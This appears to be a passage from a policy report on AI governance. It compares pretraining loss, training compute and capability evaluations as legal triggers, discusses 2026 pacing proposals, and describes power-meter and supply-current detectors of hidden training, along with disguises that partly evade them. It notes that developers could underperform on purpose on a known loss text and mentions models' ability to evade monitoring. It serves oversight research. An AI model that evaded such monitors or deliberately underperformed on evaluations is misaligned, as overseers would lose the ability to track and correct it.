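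| Secure chip modes that certify a job | Need research | Did not yet cover jobs that run on many chips |
| Verifiable training records | Need research | No efficient method with proven security |

Dean and Larsen propose a system of logs that needs no new chips. A company would record each job's owner, chip type, duration, code and data, publish a summary perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor verify it. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Nobody has yet built such a system. The logs are meant to measure how a company divides its compute between research and other uses, but they would also show how much went into each model.

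### Power meters and other hardware checks

An auditor can put a meter on the power cable to avoid relying on the company's own software. But power use indicates the number of operations only roughly, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. If the declared work might take between 100 and 200 units of energy, the auditor has to accept a reading of 200. A company that does the work with 100 units can then use the other 100 for undeclared work.

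Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this uncertainty on A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They found that a power reading could not exclude hidden work of up to 1.16 times the declared capacity of the machines. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Real schedules may not reach this upper bound, but Kimpson et al. constructed one that hid 0.41 times the declared capacity. When the auditor could repeat the declared work and had other restrictions in place, the bound fell to 0.059. For a cluster able to perform 10²⁵ operations during the audit period, this lowers the bound on undetected operations from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²³.

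The pattern of a data centre's power use over time reveals more than the total. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication among chips, while answering users' requests produces no such regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and looked for this cycle in five-minute recordings of its power use. They detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, when the operator did not try to hide the training.

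A data centre produces 288 such recordings a day, so at that rate there would be about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day, which brought the false-alarm rate down to about 0.1 percent per run. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, a model trained with disguises of this kind also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same loss. All the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

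*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, though from one chip running a model with only 168 million parameters. A sensor recorded the chip's supply current while it ran the work that the operator had declared, and a detector then flagged anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day.

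The detector's reliability depends on its first recording. When an operator left out a type of declared work, the alarm sounded almost constantly, so the auditor would know that something was wrong. When the recording secretly included training, the alarm could stay silent during later training. Kimpson recommends that auditors supervise the recording and regularly run known training to check whether the alarm sounds.

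These meters can show that undeclared training probably took place, which supports a compute rule directly and a loss rule indirectly, but they don't measure loss or capability. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around hardware checks until much more research is done, and they consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the most readily available methods. Both depend on how many people know about a violation and whether they will talk. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the equipment, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants.

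### Checking an evaluation

An auditor can confirm a high score by repeating the test, but a low score is harder to confirm because better testers might have got a higher one. To check a low score, the auditor needs experts in both the subject being tested and the technology, time for them to improve their methods, an unfiltered copy of the model that they may train further, and the full records of the company's own tests.

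Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A law that used evaluations as its trigger today would therefore depend partly on the developer's honesty.

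It would also depend on the auditor's independence. Companies usually pay for their own audits and could look for a less demanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to prevent this, as well as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditing firms. This is less of a problem for a loss check, because two auditors who follow the same procedure on the same text should get nearly the same number.

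### Why companies keep the numbers secret

Leading developers rarely publish the training compute or pretraining loss of their models, most likely for commercial reasons. Compute indicates how much a company spent and how large its next model might be. A competitor that knew both compute and loss could calculate the company's gain in effective compute, just as the company does, and so learn how efficient its methods are. Rivals might then infer that a better method exists and roughly how much it improves efficiency. A company close to a legal threshold may also prefer not to draw attention to that.

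The exceptions fit this explanation. OpenAI's published losses come from a private collection of code, so competitors cannot measure their own models on it. Anthropic revealed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but not how many each one used. The public can learn something about a trend from both disclosures, but rivals can calculate little from them. A regulator would want loss measured on the same text and in the same unit for every company, which is also what competitors would find most useful.

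Confidential audits could satisfy both sides. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay private, and note that other industries let independent auditors see private information and publish only their conclusions. An auditor could announce that a model had crossed a loss threshold without publishing the loss itself. If a rule set thresholds 0.05 nats apart, these announcements would still reveal each model's loss to within 0.05 nats, so the regulator might keep some of the auditor's conclusions confidential too.

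Checking loss is riskier for the company than checking compute, because an auditor who recomputes the loss needs the weights or a trusted way to run them, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. To reduce this risk, the auditor could work on the company's premises, or both sides could use an isolated cluster that each has inspected.

Cryptography may eventually offer another way to check a reported loss. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly while keeping the inputs secret, so it could in principle prove a particular checkpoint's loss without revealing the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports progress on such proofs for language models and for training. But Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass a proof of this kind using few resources, and Ansari's review notes that the method is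 too inefficient for training runs of the size regulators care about. Calculating loss takes far less computation than training, so proofs of loss may become practical sooner than proofs of training.

### The three measures side by side

| | Pretraining loss | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is available | At every checkpoint during training | As an estimate before training and a total afterwards | Once a model exists, often after weeks of testing |
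| Who can check it | An auditor with a secret text and a fixed procedure | Cloud providers, and auditors who can see company records | Specialists in each danger, of whom there are few |
| What access they need | The weights or output probabilities, and proof that the checkpoint is the right one | Chip-hours, billing records and training logs, plus inspections where a company owns its chips | An unfiltered model, permission to train it further, full test records and time |
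| Main weakness | A developer that knows the text can do badly on it at little cost | Reused models and better methods give more capability for the same count | A low score may reflect weak effort by the testers |

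## Combining the measures in one rule

Most people who defend one measure want to use it with others. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for loss, expressed as perplexity, but proposes common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Heim and Koessler defend compute and want evaluations to follow it. Anyone who combines several measures in one rule has to decide in what order to apply them and whether one warning is enough to act on.

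### Compute first, evaluations afterwards

Heim and Koessler's staged rule uses compute to choose which models to evaluate. They suggest adding the number of users as a measure after a model's release, so that the rule also covers very widely used models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could stop training runs above a compute threshold, with evaluations used to keep the threshold up to date. It rejects evaluations as the direct trigger because no test covers every way an AI system might fail. Instead, regulators could lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best model needed. If the new model needed half as much, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations might fall to 5 × 10²⁴. Loss could be used in the same way to adjust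 for improvements in pretraining, which is how effective compute works.

A staged rule can miss dangerous models because nobody evaluates the models that fall below the filter's threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter catches 90 percent of dangerous models and the evaluations catch 90 percent of the dangerous models they examine. Together they catch 81 percent. A lower compute threshold might catch 99 percent of dangerous models, but it would also send 40 percent of harmless ones to evaluation. If the evaluations wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless models they examine, the two stages together would catch 89 percent of dangerous models and put safeguards on 4 percent of harmless ones.

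### Requiring all signals or acting on any one

A rule can also apply several measures side by side. In an invented example, three independent tests each catch 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. A rule that requires all three tests to flag a model catches a dangerous one with a probability of 0.9³, or 73 percent, while a rule that requires at least one flag catches it with a probability of 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 percent. The last two columns show the results of applying the rules to 100 models, of which five are dangerous.

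| The rule acts when | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed, out of 5 | Harmless models flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests fire | 73% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| At least two fire | 97% | 2.8% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Any one fires | 99.9% | 27% | 0.005 | 26 |

The best rule depends on what it triggers. Running 26 unnecessary rounds of further tests may be acceptable if the rule misses almost no dangerous models, but 26 unnecessary halts to training would be very expensive, and companies would fight the rule. A law could therefore order tests after any one signal and require more than one before imposing a halt. Requiring all three would be risky even for a halt, because the rule would miss more than a quarter of the dangerous models.

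### Why the signals are not independent

The multiplication above is valid only if a model missed by one test is no more likely than other models to be missed by the next. Loss and pretraining compute do not meet this condition, because neither measures what a model gains from reinforcement learning, distillation or better agent software. Both therefore miss a model that becomes dangerous in one of these ways.

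In the extreme case, loss and compute would miss the same 10 percent of dangerous models and flag the same 10 percent of harmless ones. If evaluations still erred independently, acting on any one signal would catch 99 percent of dangerous models, missing ten times as many as in the table. The two-out-of-three rule would catch 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones, which is no better than loss alone, because loss and compute would always agree and the evaluations could never change the result.

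The real overlap is smaller than this, because better pretraining methods lower the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Evaluations can also share sources of error. If one team runs five tests with the same weak agent software, all five may underestimate a model, and counting them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. A rule therefore benefits most from combining measures that fail for different reasons.

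### Tests that apply to the company

A rule can also depend on what kind of company built the model. California applies a revenue test, but only to models above its compute threshold, so its heaviest duties don't cover a high-revenue company's efficient models that fall below the threshold. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would cover every general-purpose model from a high-revenue company, as well as models above the threshold from any other company. Many of the models covered would be minor, so the duties for those would have to be light.

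Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because risk also depends on hardware, security and how managers make decisions, and because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. They propose this for developers of frontier systems, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. This definition can include an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but applying it requires someone to measure performance and decide which older model the new one matches.

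Research spending would be a more timely test than revenue, because a start-up may spend billions on training before it sells anything. However, accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research, and a company could move some of the work to a partner. Neither test would cover a small team that cheaply distils a dangerous model from a stronger one. A company-level test therefore works better as an additional way to bring a model under the law than as a condition that every covered model has to meet.

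### How pacing proposals define a stronger model

In 2026 several proposals went beyond testing and aimed to control how fast AI improves. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build their successors. Amodei's November plan would make developers wait before using a much stronger model for this work. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. It would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

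Neither phrase names a measure or a number, and the effect of the rule also depends on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose a company counts a rise of five points on a capability index as significant, and each month's new model scores two points higher than the last. If the company compares each model with the one before, no model has to wait, even though scores rise by 20 points in ten months. If it compares each model with the last one that had to wait, every third model has to wait. Anthropic's former testing rule avoided this problem by comparing new models with the last one to go through full testing.

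Lifland's estimates show how much the definition could affect the delay. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls the assumption generous. A wait that applied only to large improvements would presumably achieve less. Lifland estimates that the 14-day version, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if the full wait applied to each of six more generations of Claude, the total would be only 12 weeks.

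*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that avoids defining a model's strength. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A model's age is easy to check and hard to dispute, but the rule would delay the use of trivial improvements for as long as dramatic ones. Auditors would also still have to identify which uses count as AI research.

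The main proposals differ as follows:

| Proposal | What the rule looks at | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, plan for legislation | Whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities" | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic, current experiment | Whether a model advances the frontier | A wait of 14 days |
| Pachocki | Loss and other measurements | Developers stay below a common limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
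| Lifland and colleagues, age rule | Time since training ended | No use in AI research for perhaps nine months |
| Lifland and colleagues, risk rule | Outside assessors' estimate of the danger | Each company stays below a maximum, for example a 1 percent existential risk per month |
| Dean and Larsen | How a company divides its compute | No more than 15 percent for research on capabilities |
| ptd | A score of 205 on the Epoch index | A quarter of compute goes to safety |

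The risk rule comes closest to what regulators care about, and Lifland and colleagues consider it ideal if governments can carry it out well. It also depends most on judgement. A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, so even a modest disagreement among assessors would matter a lot. Dean and Larsen's limit doesn't require estimating a model's strength. They roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they expect to be too short to prevent disaster without further measures.

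Kaplan's reply to Pachocki calls for using several measures together, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Part of the reason is that Kaplan expects developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning if only pretraining is capped, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to a passage quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

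Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share part of this worry. They think later training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build still stronger AI despite the limit. Companies would also keep finding better pretraining methods that they could not yet use, and capability could rise very quickly if the limit ended or somebody stole those methods. Larsen and colleagues still favor a loss limit with an outside adjudicator, because it would buy time and give regulators a standard to improve. They would favor it more if it also slowed the search for better methods.

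These arguments suggest that a pacing limit should take effect when any one of its measures reaches its threshold. Otherwise a company could keep its pretraining loss just above the threshold and make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. But acting on any one measure also produces the most false alarms, and under a pacing limit each false alarm would delay a company's research.

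A pacing rule also has to cover models that are never released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period starts when training ends. One that started at release would be useless if a company had already been using such a model for research.

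### Trigger points during development

A developer can learn that a model is unusually strong before training ends. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set "trigger points" for lighter tests, such as automated ones, during a model's development and use. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computation used per answer, or the tools a model can use. These are only examples, so a company could add pretraining loss.

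Amodei's plan instead uses events as triggers. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This rule involves no measurement that anyone could dispute, but it would not reveal that a run already under way was going unexpectedly well.

### Loss as an alarm during training

Before a training run, the developer could use smaller models to forecast how pretraining loss will fall, and record the forecast. During the run, it would measure loss on the same text at each checkpoint. If loss fell below the forecast by more than an agreed margin, the developer would run its dangerous-capability tests earlier than planned.

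Suppose a developer trains a model of Chinchilla's size on 1.4 trillion tokens and plans to test it at the end. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula forecasts a loss of 1.97 nats halfway through and 1.94 at the end. If the halfway checkpoint already has a loss of 1.94, it predicts text as well as the developer expected the finished model to. Testing it then gives warning half a run earlier than the planned test would. The gap between expected and actual loss would really be more than 0.03 nats, because checkpoints from the middle of a run usually have a higher loss than the formula gives.

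The margin has to allow for errors in the forecast. If forecasts are typically off by 0.01 nats in either direction, a margin of 0.02 nats would cause a false alarm at about 2 percent of checks. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks would be 21 percent. In practice it would be lower, because a forecast that is wrong at one checkpoint will probably be wrong in the same direction at the next.

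An alarm based only on surprise would miss progress that the developer expected. OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast in 2026 as in previous years, but its researchers may have forecast much of that fall before each run. A company could also file an optimistic forecast to avoid triggering the alarm. The rule therefore needs a second condition that brings tests forward whenever loss falls a set amount below that of the last fully tested model, even if the developer predicted the drop.

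### What the alarm costs, and whether checkpoint tests could replace it

Measuring loss costs almost nothing, even at 20 checkpoints, and developers already train small models to forecast it. The main expense comes after an alarm. A raw checkpoint is bad at following instructions, so testers have to train it further before they can judge its abilities, and experts may need weeks to examine it. If training stopped in the meantime, leaving 50,000 chips idle at a rental price of $2 an hour each would cost $2.4 million a day. A rule could avoid most of that cost by letting training continue during the tests, but the model would then keep improving.

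A developer could instead run automated evaluations at every checkpoint, and more often as the model approaches the strength of its best predecessor. These tests require no forecast, and they measure abilities directly, so they can detect a gain in hacking or biology that barely changes average loss. A developer that already runs them might gain little from adding a loss alarm.

Loss would still help where automated tests give no early warning, because it usually keeps falling while scores are stuck at zero on a hard test or near the maximum on an easy one. It could also help a developer decide when to call in experts, whose trials are too slow to repeat at every checkpoint, but it would not help decide which ability they should examine.

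Developers could settle much of this disagreement with records they already have. They could find the points in past training runs where loss fell faster than forecast and check whether dangerous abilities rose soon afterwards. They could also check how often automated tests on the same checkpoints would have given the warning just as early.
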